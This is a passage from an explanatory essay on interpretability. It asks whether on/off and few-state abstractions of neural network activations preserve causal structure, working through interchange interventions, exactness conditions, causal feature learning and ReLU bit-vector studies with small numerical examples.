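# Do binary and discrete abstractions of neural networks preserve causal structure?

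## Units, discrete states and causal models

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Along the way it computes numbers with many decimal places, and a large network computes millions of them for a single input. Researchers who want to know how a network arrives at its output often replace these numbers with a coarser description, in which a part of the network is either on or off, or is in one of a few states. This is a discrete abstraction. Each of its variables has finitely many states, and each state stands for a set of numbers. Such a description may fit everything the network does when nobody interferes with it, but a causal explanation must also predict what happens when someone changes a number during the computation. How often on/off and few-state descriptions can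 do this is an open question.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A unit is one scalar component inside a network, such as a neuron, and its activation is the number it takes on a given input. Units come in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example with only two units between input and output. The network receives two inputs, a and b, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output true only when both are true. Its two units compute

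unit 1 = 0.45a + 0.05b
unit 2 = 0.05a + 0.50b

and the output step adds the two activations and subtracts 1. A result above zero counts as true, anything else as false.

| Input (a, b) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum minus 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

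Practical networks also pass each unit's sum through a non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so that ReLU(0.45) is 0.45 and ReLU(−0.5) is 0. Adding ReLU to the two units here changes nothing, since neither is ever negative. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, many of the units that researchers study sit in blocks that multiply a list of numbers by one matrix, apply a non-linear function and multiply by a second matrix. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the original transformer used ReLU in these blocks and that newer models such as Llama 3 use a gated variant called SwiGLU. A ReLU unit has a built-in off state because it outputs exactly zero over a whole range of inputs, but SwiGLU is smooth, so researchers have to choose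 which values count as off.

Single units are often a poor basis for a description, because one unit may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in a layer's activations, or components learned from those activations, that they treat as one meaningful variable. The survey also requires that raising or lowering a feature change the behaviour tied to its concept. In the small network, the sum of the two units is a feature in this sense, because the output step uses only that sum. Neither unit holds the sum alone. A feature also has an activation (1.05 on the input (1, 1)), so the same question of how to divide numbers into states arises for features and units.

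### From numbers to states

To binarize a unit, a researcher picks a threshold and replaces the activation with one of two values, depending on whether it is above or below the threshold. With the threshold at 0.25, unit 1 is on for (1, 1) and (1, 0) and off otherwise, so its state matches input a, and the state of unit 2 matches input b. With the threshold at zero, as in ReLU, both units are on for every input except (0, 0), so each state means "at least one input is true". Changing the threshold leaves the network the same but changes the hypothesis, because the threshold is part of the hypothesis.

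Rounding and clustering give more than two states. Rounding moves each activation to the nearest point on a fixed grid, while clustering groups nearby values among the activations a unit takes on real inputs. Three states for unit 1 could be "below 0.25", "0.25 to 0.475" and "above 0.475", which would separate 0.45 from 0.50, a difference the binary description discards. Within-state variation is the remaining difference between activations in the same state. The abstraction map is the function that assigns a state of the simpler description to each state of the network.

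Some units need more than two states. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports, from informal exploration, a bracket-counting component that takes one value outside lists, another inside a list, and a third inside a nested list. The values of other components in the same models grow continuously through a text, which lets the model attend more to recent words. A small set of states seems unlikely to suit those components.

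Discrete states are useful partly because they make a network easier for people to understand. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the causal facts about a network are in a sense already known, since they are the weights and the functions applied to them, but that these facts give a human reader no understanding. A person can, however, read and dispute a rule such as "If both units are on, the output is true."

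Having few states also makes exhaustive checking possible, at least on a small scale. Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand that compares two pairs of shapes and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. Each of the four positions can hold one of three shapes, which gives 81 inputs. Combining one input with an internal state from another gives 6,561 cases, and combining it with two internal states from two further inputs gives 531,441, few enough for a computer to run them all. This advantage shrinks fast as units are added, since thirty binary units have more than a billion joint states.

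The third motive is a worry that exact magnitudes hide information. If a researcher shows that a feature is active exactly when a text mentions a colour, that still doesn't explain how strongly it is active. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* argues that a full account must either explain the strength or claim that it has no significance. It tests the second option by putting a step function at every component and measuring how much worse the model does its task. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, make a related complaint about sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations with a few active features from a large set. Many of these features make sense only when they are strongly active. Restricting them to 0 or 1 stops uninterpretable information from being "smuggled in" through variation in their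 strength, but makes the copy of the original activations less accurate. Because both methods impose discreteness, interventions are still needed to find out whether an unaltered network ignores the magnitudes.

### Networks as causal models

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. The mechanisms determine a graph. In Geiger and colleagues' definition, an arrow runs from Y to X if, for some setting of the other variables, changing Y changes X. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, if unit 1 is set to 0.9 while the input is (0, 1), the output step computes 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, which counts as true. The inputs stay the same because the intervention affects only later steps.

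A neural network already fits this definition, with its inputs, units and outputs as the variables and its arithmetic as the mechanisms. In a comparison of testing methods on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site, Erik and coauthors note that a deterministic causal model without loops is the same thing as a computational graph.

Researchers have more control over neural networks than over most systems people study causally. They can overwrite an activation exactly with a line of code, whereas nobody can set an economy's inflation rate to three per cent and hold everything else still. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, therefore call networks closed and controlled systems, without the usual problem of unobserved causes. The main difficulty is finding a simpler model worth testing.

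An obvious candidate causal model for the small network has two binary variables, P and Q. P copies input a, Q copies input b, and the output is true when P and Q are both true. The hypothesis is that unit 1 corresponds to P and unit 2 to Q, with 0.25 as the threshold between on and off.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests such a hypothesis by running the network on one input (the base) while replacing part of its activations with those from another input (the source). With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the researcher overwrites unit 1 with 0.45, its activation on the source, and leaves unit 2 at 0.50, its activation on the base. The output step computes 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network outputs false. The same swap in the causal model sets P to its source value, true, and leaves Q at its base value, also true. The causal model therefore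 predicts true, which doesn't match the network's output.

Keeping the base at (0, 1) and going through all four sources gives this:

| Source | Unit 1 (from source) | Unit 2 (from base) | Sum minus 1 | Network | Causal model | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | false | true | no |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | false | true | no |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false | false | yes |
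| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | false | false | yes |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the simpler model's prediction. It is 50% over these four cases. Testing both units on all 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 cases. The network and the simpler model disagree in six of them, so Geiger and colleagues report an IIA of 81.25% for a network that is right on every input.

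Even that figure overstates the agreement. The causal model predicts true in only eight of the 32 cases, so a broken network that always output false would score 75%. The working network gets two of those eight right, both of them swaps of (1, 1) with itself, which change nothing. The score also depends on how cases are counted. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) defines IIA as the proportion of input pairs for which the intervention matches for every variable of the simpler model. The six failures fall on six different pairs, so by that definition the same network scores ten out of 16, or 62.5%. For large networks, researchers can only sample the pairs, so the score also depends on the sample.

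The procedure also works for variables with more than two states. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers, where the hypothesis is that one part of the network holds the sum of the first two. With (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, that part should carry over 4 + 5 = 9, and the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. If the inputs are single digits, the variable for the sum of the first two has 19 possible states.

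The failures in the table count against the hypothesis even though they involve a state the network never enters by itself. No input gives unit 1 the activation 0.45 and unit 2 the activation 0.50 at the same time. But the hypothesis was that unit 1 affects the output only through being on or off, and 0.45 counts as on. If 0.45 has a smaller effect than 0.50, the hypothesis is incomplete. Erik grants that such states don't obviously matter to someone who cares only about behaviour on actual inputs, but says that anyone who plans to edit activations has a strong reason to test them.

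Geiger and colleagues also repair the fault with a single training step, using the output that the causal model predicts after a swap as the target. This step changes the weight 0.45 to 0.5012 and the weight 0.50 to 0.5512, shifts the other numbers in the output step slightly, and makes all 32 cases agree. Unit 1 still has two different "on" activations, 0.5012 and 0.5512, but this variation is harmless because the output no longer depends on which of them it gets.

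### Three meanings of "preserving causal structure"

People use "preserves causal structure" to mean three things about a discrete abstraction. The network's output may stay the same when discrete values replace its activations. Interventions on the discrete states may have the effects the abstraction predicts. Or the abstraction's graph, which shows which variables depend on which, may be correct. An abstraction can meet some of these conditions and not others.

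A substitution test checks the first by replacing the network's activations with the values the abstraction allows and measuring the change in output. In the unrepaired network, setting "on" to 0.50 for unit 1 and 0.55 for unit 2, and "off" to 0 for both, leaves all four outputs unchanged. But the same network failed every genuine swap for which the causal model predicts true. The substitution replaced the weaker "on" activations, 0.45 and 0.50, with the stronger ones, so it never tested whether the weaker ones have the same effect. The result also depends on the values chosen. If each state is instead set to the average of its activations, the two "on" values are 0.475 and 0.525, their sum is exactly 1, and the network gets (1, 1) wrong.

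Those swaps failed by 0.05 at most, but such failures can be much larger than rounding errors. Geiger and colleagues describe a ReLU network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. Its three units compute ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x + y), and the output is half their sum. They merge the first two units into one binary variable, "x is at least y", and present the resulting model, which outputs x or y according to that variable, as an abstraction of the network. The model gives the right output for every input, but it fails when the base input is (3, 1) and the first two units are given their activations from (10, 1). The binary variable has the same state on both inputs, so the model predicts 3. But the first unit's activation goes from 2 to 9, so the network outputs (9 + 0 + 4)/2 = 6.5. The output depends on how active the first unit is, which the binary variable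 doesn't record.

In the small network, unit 1 depends on both inputs, since b enters with a weight of 0.05, but in the graph P depends on a alone. The graph is still correct about the states, because b never moves unit 1 across the threshold. Geiger and colleagues count it as an advantage of causal abstraction that a densely connected network can have a sparsely connected description. So a graph is correct if it is correct about the states, even if it omits some of the network's connections. By that standard, the graph of P and Q was correct even before the repair, when the predicted effects were wrong.

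A perfect IIA also does not guarantee a correct graph. IIA compares only final outputs, and Erik notes that an explanation can therefore contain "hallucinated circuits", mechanisms absent from the network that happen not to affect the output. If a network's output is constant, any account of its internals would pass. When IIA is 100% for a model with a single intermediate variable, that model is a causal abstraction of the network, but this is not guaranteed with several such variables. To rule out invented mechanisms, a researcher has to compare the intermediate states themselves, which requires writing down or learning the abstraction map.

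## When a discrete description can be causally exact

The two-unit network failed its swaps because two activations that both counted as "on" had different effects on the output. This broke the general condition, stated in *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), that a simpler model is exact if two procedures always end in the same state. The first is to make a change inside the detailed model, run that model and abstract the result. The second is to translate the input and the change into the simpler model's terms and run the simpler model.

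With N for the network and D for the discrete description, the condition is

τ(N(u, X ← x)) = D(τ_U(u), ω(X ← x))

for every input u and every allowed intervention X ← x, which sets the units X to the values x. N(u, X ← x) is the full list of the network's values after that intervention, τ is the abstraction map, τ_U translates inputs and ω translates interventions. The map must also reach every state of the description, so that the description contains no possibilities without a counterpart in the network.

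The mapping from network states to states of the description determines ω, which translates interventions on the network into interventions on the description. Setting a unit h to 3 translates into "set H to on" only if the network states with h = 3 map onto exactly those states of the description in which H is on. The same rule fixes the translation of every other intervention. Beckers and Halpern adopted this rule because an earlier definition, by Rubenstein and colleagues, let researchers choose ω and so counted very different models as abstractions of each other. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, X2 copies X1 in one model, while the two variables are independent in the other. If the only allowed interventions set X1 in the copying model and set both variables to the same value in the other, each model counts as an abstraction of the other under the earlier definition.

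Thresholds on single units belong to a special case that Beckers and Halpern call constructive abstraction. Each variable in the description has its own group of units, the groups don't overlap, and the description ignores any remaining units. Geiger and colleagues note that the functions for the individual variables then determine the whole map τ, so a list of thresholds specifies τ completely. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every abstraction that supports all interventions on its own variables has this form. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents counterexamples, so a network may have an exact description even when no division of its units into separate groups would produce one.

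### What exactness asks of a threshold

Suppose a threshold divides the activations of h into off and on, and that a and b both count as on. Setting h to a and setting h to b then translate into the same intervention, "set H to on". For a given input the description makes one prediction about that intervention, so the network's two results must look the same after abstraction. Since this has to hold for every input and whatever the other units do, the requirement is

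if s(a) = s(b), then F(a, r) = F(b, r) for every r

where s gives the state of an activation, r stands for the values of the other units that the later computation uses, and F gives the later variables that the description keeps. Beckers and Halpern issue the same warning about sums. Nobody should merge X, Y and Z into X + Y + Z if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

How strict this requirement is depends on which variables the description keeps. If it keeps only the answer a network chooses, the network's confidence can change as long as the answer stays the same, but if it keeps the exact numerical output, every difference in that output matters. The requirement must also hold for every r, and a pair of activations may be interchangeable on most inputs yet differ on the few where another unit is close to a threshold. If the requirement holds for each unit of a layer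 separately, it holds for the whole layer, because changing one unit at a time can turn any set of activations into any other with the same states, and no step alters the outcome.

A ReLU unit's "off" state meets the requirement automatically because it contains only one activation, zero. The "on" state may not, because it contains every positive activation. If a later step multiplies the activation by 0.5, it produces 0.5 from an activation of 1 and 1.5 from an activation of 3. Whether this difference affects the network's output depends on the rest of the computation.

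### One reader, two readers, and a sum

Suppose a network's output y is 1 when an activation h exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise, and a binary description calls h "on" above some threshold and "off" otherwise. If the threshold is 0, then 1 and 3 both count as "on", but setting h to 1 gives y = 0 and setting it to 3 gives y = 1. The description would have to predict both results for the same intervention, turning h on. If the threshold is 2, every "on" value gives y = 1 and every "off" value gives y = 0, so the description is exact. If h can take any value, no other threshold works, because values between that threshold and 2 would be in the wrong state.

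If real inputs only ever give h the values 0 and 3, however, thresholding h at 0 is exact under every interchange intervention, because a swap can only set h to 0 or 3. The description fails if someone sets h to 1 directly. Exactness always depends on which interventions are allowed, which is why Beckers and Halpern include them in the definition of a causal model.

Now let two later units read h, one with a cutoff at 1 and the other with a cutoff at 2.

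| Activation of h | Reader with cutoff 1 | Reader with cutoff 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 |
| above 1, up to 2 | 1 | 0 |
| above 2 | 1 | 1 |

A description that keeps both readers needs three states for h, because any two-state version merges rows that differ in at least one reader. If the description drops one reader, two states are enough. In general, k readers with k different cutoffs require k + 1 states, so a unit that looks binary when the description includes only one later unit may need many states when the description covers the whole next layer.

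Most units in a network do not get a private reader of this kind, because later units respond to weighted sums. Let y = 1 when h1 + h2 exceeds 3, with both activations free to take any value from 0 to 3. Pick any two activations of h1, a smaller one a and a larger one b. Choose h2 larger than 3 − b but no larger than 3 − a. Then a + h2 is at most 3 and gives y = 0, while b + h2 is above 3 and gives y = 1. For a = 1 and b = 1.2, for example, h2 = 1.9 gives sums of 2.9 and 3.1. Every pair of activations therefore has some value of h2 that separates them, and no two can share a state. No finite partition of h1 alone is exact. (A computer stores numbers with finitely many digits, so strictly speaking there is one, which gives every storable number its own state and simplifies nothing.)

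The argument depends on h2 varying continuously. If h2 only takes the values 0 and 2, then h1 has two relevant cutoffs, 3 and 1, and its activations fall into at most three states. So whether one unit is discrete depends on which values its neighbours take. A layer may have an exact on/off description because the activations of all its units cluster tightly and leave a gap around each cutoff, even though every later unit computes a sum. The two-unit network works this way after its repair, when the sum with both units on is safely above the cutoff and every other sum is below it.

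We can also describe both units with one joint variable S, which is on when h1 + h2 exceeds 3. This description is exact with only two states, but it can't represent an intervention on h1 alone. Setting h1 to 2, for example, leaves S on or off depending on h2. Beckers and Halpern show the same problem with a falling object. The detailed model contains velocity v, height h and mass m, and the simpler one contains kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting the mass alone changes both energies, but under the translation rule it corresponds to no intervention in the simpler model, since any pair of energies is still possible for that mass. The simpler model is exact only if we restrict interventions to those that set all three quantities at once.

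This can also happen in networks whose units are already binary. Another of Beckers and Halpern's examples has three binary units and two features that share the third. The first feature is on when unit 1 or unit 3 is on, and the second when unit 2 or unit 3 is on. If only unit 3 is on, both features are on, and switching it off turns both off. But every combination of the two features remains possible with unit 3 off, so the rule again translates switching unit 3 off into "do nothing", and the description wrongly predicts that both features stay on. Learned features that overlap in the same units could fail this way even if each were perfectly binary.

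### Ambiguous manipulations

When a state lumps together activations with different effects, the instruction "turn h on" is incomplete. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, examines this problem in causal inference generally. The usual example is total cholesterol, which is roughly the sum of LDL and HDL. Suppose LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. If a patient has an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50, a doctor could bring the total from 180 to 200 by raising LDL to 150 or by raising HDL to 70. The first change raises the risk and the second lowers it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol by 20 is undefined until someone specifies how it is raised.

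In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) give the milder example of setting a room to 70°F. In principle, someone could superheat one corner and freeze the rest. Nobody worries about this, because ordinary heaters have fans that spread the warmth. The paper proposes representing such knowledge as an intervention distribution, which gives the probability that a high-level intervention comes about through each of the low-level ones that would realise it.

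For a network, the researcher supplies this distribution, often without stating it. In the earlier example, y = 1 when the unit's activation exceeds 2, but the badly chosen threshold counts the unit as "on" above 0. Suppose that 30% of the unit's "on" activations on real inputs exceed 2, and that the average "on" activation is 1.4. A researcher who turns the unit on by copying a random "on" activation from another input gets y = 1 in 30% of runs. A researcher who uses the average never gets y = 1, and one who sets the unit to 3 always does. All three would say they turned the same unit on. If an effect depends this heavily on the choice of value, the on/off description hasn't captured what the unit does.

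### Finding the states from data

So far the cutoffs were known in advance, but in a trained network somebody has to find them. The obvious approach is to look at which activations occur with which outputs. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, show when this is a reasonable start. They ask which properties of an image cause a behaviour and compare two ways of sorting images into classes. The observational partition groups images if the behaviour is equally probable whenever any of them occurs, while the causal partition groups them if the behaviour is equally probable when an experimenter imposes any of them. By their causal coarsening theorem, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one. In that case, classes that differ in their effects also differ in the data, but the data may contain extra divisions unrelated to effects.

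Inside a network, too, observational data can suggest more states than matter causally. Suppose y is 1 when h exceeds 2 or when another unit g is on. Suppose also that g is on for 40% of the inputs that put h between 1 and 2, but for none that put h at 1 or below. In the data, h then appears to have three states: y is never 1 when h is at most 1, is 1 for 40% of inputs when h is between 1 and 2, and is always 1 when h exceeds 2. But overwriting h with 0.5 has the same effect on y as overwriting it with 1.5, because g doesn't change. The lower two states are therefore causally equivalent, and the only cutoff is at 2.

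*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) proves a later version of the theorem and uses it to reduce the number of experiments needed, because a researcher who already has the observational classes only needs to test which of them to merge. In a simulated neural recording experiment with known causal classes, clustering the values of the effect variable by similarity alone would have cut the true classes in half. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by first sorting their values into bins. Activations need this version because they are continuous. However, a bin that runs from 1.5 to 2.5 would mix values from both sides of the cutoff at 2, and merging bins afterwards can't separate them.

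"Almost always" here means that the exceptions have measure zero. They require a coincidence, such as a hidden influence that exactly cancels a causal difference. However, a trained network is not a random draw from all possible networks, and the theorem does not rule out that training produces such a cancellation.

A larger gap separates these causal classes from exactness, because the classes compare probabilities averaged over everything else that varies. Suppose y is 1 when exactly one of two binary units, h and g, is on, and g is on for half the inputs. Then y = 1 with probability one half whether an experimenter turns h on or off. The two states of h would therefore land in a single class, although switching h flips y every time. Comparisons of equality have this structure, and researchers often use them as test tasks. The classes also depend on which effect is chosen, and *Causal Feature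 Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) makes this explicit in its definition. A partition that is right for one later unit may therefore be too coarse when a second unit is also considered.

### Nearly exact descriptions

Chalupka and colleagues also applied their method to the climate. They reduced maps of wind and sea surface temperature over the equatorial Pacific to a pair of high-level variables, one state of which corresponded to El Niño. They required the high-level wind variable to have the same effect whichever actual winds realised it, but the model they learned met this requirement only approximately. Beckers and colleagues think that high-level models in science are generally like this, and they define a distance from exactness that is zero when the exact condition holds. It is the largest gap between the results of the two routes, across all allowed interventions and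 inputs, under the translation of the inputs that makes this largest gap smallest.

Taking the largest gap can give a slightly misplaced threshold the same distance as a badly misplaced one. If the true cutoff is 2 and a researcher sets the threshold at 1.9, an activation of 1.95 still gives the wrong output, so the distance is 1, the same as for a threshold at 0. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer less strict versions for cases in which people want to exclude rare boundary states. One averages over inputs and the ways of carrying out an intervention, and takes the maximum only over high-level interventions. If 1% of the "on" activations lie between 1.9 and 2, the distance for the threshold at 1.9 falls to 0.01, while the threshold at 0 has a distance of 0.7 under the distribution used above.

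IIA, the share of swaps with the predicted outcome, averages over even more, because it pools all the high-level interventions, while the averaged distance uses only the worst one. In the unrepaired two-unit network, the worst is turning on P and Q together, which is also the intervention that matters most to the network's task. Unit 1 has the "on" activations 0.50 and 0.45, and unit 2 has 0.55 and 0.50. The description predicts a true output for all four combinations, but only 0.50 with 0.55 produces one. If a wrong output counts as a distance of 1 and the four combinations are equally likely, the averaged distance is 0.75, even though the network's IIA was 81.25%.

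Abstraction can also magnify small errors. Suppose a description is exact for a rounded version of a network, and rounding changes no activation by more than 0.01. The description may still not be close to exact for the original. For example, if the description treats a later unit as on above 2 and off below it, a unit with activation 1.995 in the original and 2.005 in the rounded version changes from off to on. Beckers and colleagues prove a bound that multiplies the original error by the largest ratio of a difference after abstraction to the difference before it. Here that ratio is at least 100, counting off as 0 and on as 1.

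### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

A researcher whose thresholds fail can look for a better map, such as one that combines units or transforms a whole layer before reading off the states. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that if this search has no limits, finding a map that works is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm. They use alignment maps, which are reversible functions that turn a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to the algorithm's variables, swaps their values between inputs, and converts the result back into activations. The paper proves that for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions, there is an alignment map under which every such swap has the outcome that the algorithm predicts.

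The assumptions are weaker than one might expect for such a strong conclusion:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost surely true of transformers before training, if their numbers have unlimited precision.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
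- The network has room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task, so that it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The proof builds a lookup table and does not use the network's own way of solving the task. Because every input leaves a distinct pattern of activations, the map can give each new coordinate a code number that identifies the entire pattern, and the table lists the value the algorithm's variable should have for each code. A swap then creates combinations of codes that no input produces. There are only countably many of these combinations, but uncountably many activation patterns lead to any given output, so the map can send each combination to an unused pattern that gives the right output.

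Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps to see whether the problem arises in practice. In one task, small networks learned the same comparison of two pairs as the hand-built network, but with vectors instead of shapes, and were more than 99% accurate. Maps that used individual neurons unchanged generally gave the lowest IIA. A non-linear map brought IIA close to its maximum in every layer. Linear maps did well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which on its own might suggest that the intermediate results are gone by then. The most complex maps reached over 80% IIA even on untrained networks with random weights. For one algorithm, which copies the first vector into a variable, IIA stayed around 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to their non-linear map's limited capacity.

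Their experiments on language models test a description with a single binary variable. The models read sentences in which two people appear and one then gives something to the other, and must name the recipient. The variable records which of the two names is repeated as the giver. Among the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the description perfectly with untrained models of every size, down to 31 million parameters. The largest model started to get the task right around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect IIA at every step, including step zero. With linear maps, IIA roughly tracked the model's performance on the task and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

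The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, as Sutter and colleagues partly point out. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, IIA was low. A test on new names would therefore have exposed the lookup table. But the maps did generalise to unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set was too weak. Linear maps aren't entirely reliable either, since they sometimes reached an IIA above the model's own accuracy.

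A threshold on a single unit leaves almost no room for this trick, because it uses the activations as they are and the researcher can adjust only one number apart from the choice of unit. If such a description passes a demanding set of interventions, its success is due to the network's own computation. However, the description may fail even though the network does represent the variable, because the representation is spread over many units. The choice of unit also leaves some freedom, since a search through thousands of units will find a few that fit a small sample by luck.

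Joint states bring the problem back because five binary units have 32 joint states, which a researcher can sort into two classes in more than four billion ways. The variable S avoided this problem because it used h1 + h2, a sum that the network itself computes. If a researcher picked a joint state only because it gave the right answers, it would be closer to the lookup table. Méloux and colleagues found that one network can match several algorithms and one algorithm can match several circuits. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, draw a more general conclusion from this, treating alignment with an algorithm as necessary for an explanation but not as proof that the network implements the algorithm.

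### Inputs that never come apart

Even a simple map can mislead if the inputs are too limited. Interpretability researchers have debated a puzzle about a network with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, in which a unit h copies x1 and the output copies h, so x2 has no influence on the output. Suppose the network only ever receives (0, 0) and (1, 1). Now take a description in which a variable A determines a variable B, and B determines the output, and match A to x2 and B to h. The description predicts every value correctly on both inputs. It also correctly predicts the effect of overwriting h. On (0, 0), for example, setting h to 1 makes the output 1 in both the network and the description. The description is therefore valid by the exactness condition, even though it names the wrong input as the cause. The error appears only on inputs where x1 and x2 differ, such as (1, 0), where the network outputs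 1 and the description predicts 0.

Adding the condition "valid when x1 = x2" makes the description's predictions correct, but it doesn't make x2 the cause of anything. A conditional description like this has a use, because networks do learn shortcuts that hold on nearly all their inputs and break on contrived ones, and an account of typical behaviour should be able to describe them. But people examine mechanisms partly to predict what will happen on inputs they haven't tried, where the condition may not hold.

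Testing a finite set of inputs cannot settle whether a discrete description is causally exact. For any network that fits the description on those inputs, it is possible to construct another that behaves identically on all of them and differently on one more. Some assumption about the inputs is therefore unavoidable. In an extreme case, Beckers and Halpern show that two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other under Rubenstein and colleagues' definition if there is only one possible input and no interventions are allowed.

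The puzzle arises only if nobody sets x1 and x2 separately, but researchers can do this inside a network. If two units are on for exactly the same inputs, researchers can overwrite one and leave the other alone to see which of them the output depends on. They can also set a unit to values it rarely takes to see whether the threshold is in the right place.

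## On/off patterns observed in trained neurons

Overwriting a unit is the direct way to find out what depends on it, but much research into on/off patterns begins with observation. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records which neurons are on for each one, and looks for structure. This takes little compute and requires no guess about the network's algorithm. However, two neurons can switch on together even if neither influences the other.

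### ReLU bit vectors

The on/off pattern of a layer of ReLU units is a string of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each unit that is active on the given input. *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls this string the layer's bit vector. The bit vectors divide the possible inputs into regions. All inputs in a region have the same bit vectors, and fixing the bits removes every non-linear step, so the network computes a single linear formula there. For example, the earlier network that outputs the larger of x and y has bits 1, 0, 1 on the input (3, 1), and its formula is ((x − y) + (x + y))/2, which equals x. The input (10, 1) has the same bits and the same formula.

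The result still depends on the numbers that go into the formula, since the earlier swap changed this network's output from 3 to 6.5 without changing any bits.

The main argument for ignoring activation magnitudes is that their scale is arbitrary. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by 2, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. On an input of 2, the activation is 3 and the unit contributes 9 to the next layer. If we multiply the unit's incoming weight and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten, the activation becomes 30, but the contribution is still 0.3 × 30 = 9. The same rescaling works for every input and every positive factor c, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). The two networks compute the same function and have the same bit vectors, but the unit's activation is ten times larger in the second, which could change its position in a ranking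 of units by activation.

The argument doesn't show that differences between a unit's activations are unimportant. On an input of 3.5, the original unit has an activation of 6 and contributes 18, twice as much as on an input of 2, and the same is true after rescaling. Rescaling only changes the unit of measurement, like switching from metres to centimetres. Multiplying each activation by its outgoing weight also removes the arbitrary scale while keeping the differences. The argument also relies on a property of ReLU that the smooth function in SwiGLU lacks.

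Jamil's doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks*, uses bit vectors partly because activation magnitudes are sensitive to rescaling and mix up whether a unit takes part with how strongly it fires. The university has embargoed the full text until January 2028, but the public abstract reports that bit vectors compress the activations 60-fold. It also introduces Quant-CAM, which uses bit vectors to highlight the parts of an image behind a classification. On the image classifier ResNet-50, Quant-CAM outperformed the established method Score-CAM by 8% on a deletion test and 2% on an insertion test, and took minutes instead of hours. The deletion test removes the highlighted pixels from an image, the insertion test adds them to an empty one, and both track the classifier's confidence.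 Both tests intervene on the image, so they show that the bits help locate evidence in the picture, but not what flipping a bit inside the network would do.

Bit vectors also retain a lot of information about the class of an image. *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection* (Jamil et al.) measures how closely the bit vectors of images from two classes agree, then uses only these similarities to split the images into two groups. At the last ReLU layer, the split matched the true classes with better than 95% accuracy. A simple classifier also separated adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network, from ordinary ones with over 95% accuracy. But a classifier outside the network can use information that the network's later layers ignore.

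Outside ReLU networks, the choice of threshold varies. *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data* (2024) uses zero for an image network with ReLU units, and also for the language models Pythia and OPT, giving as its reason that their activations average about zero in every layer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes another common choice, counting a neuron's highest activations, such as the top 5%, as on. It typically tunes this fraction separately for each scoring method, choosing the value that performs best on a small set of neurons. A neuron could therefore be on for half of all inputs in one study and for one in twenty in another. Rescaling the activations doesn't affect which ones fall in the top 5%, because that depends only on their order, but the network's behavior need not change at the 95th percentile.

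A single threshold may not be enough for some neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) finds that, in several language models, even neurons chosen for their link to one concept respond to multiple concepts. The activations for fine-grained concepts often form bell-shaped clusters with little overlap, so a threshold below all the clusters would merge the concepts. This finding is also correlational, and the paper presents the benefits of manipulating particular ranges as a hypothesis.

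### Neuron dependency graphs

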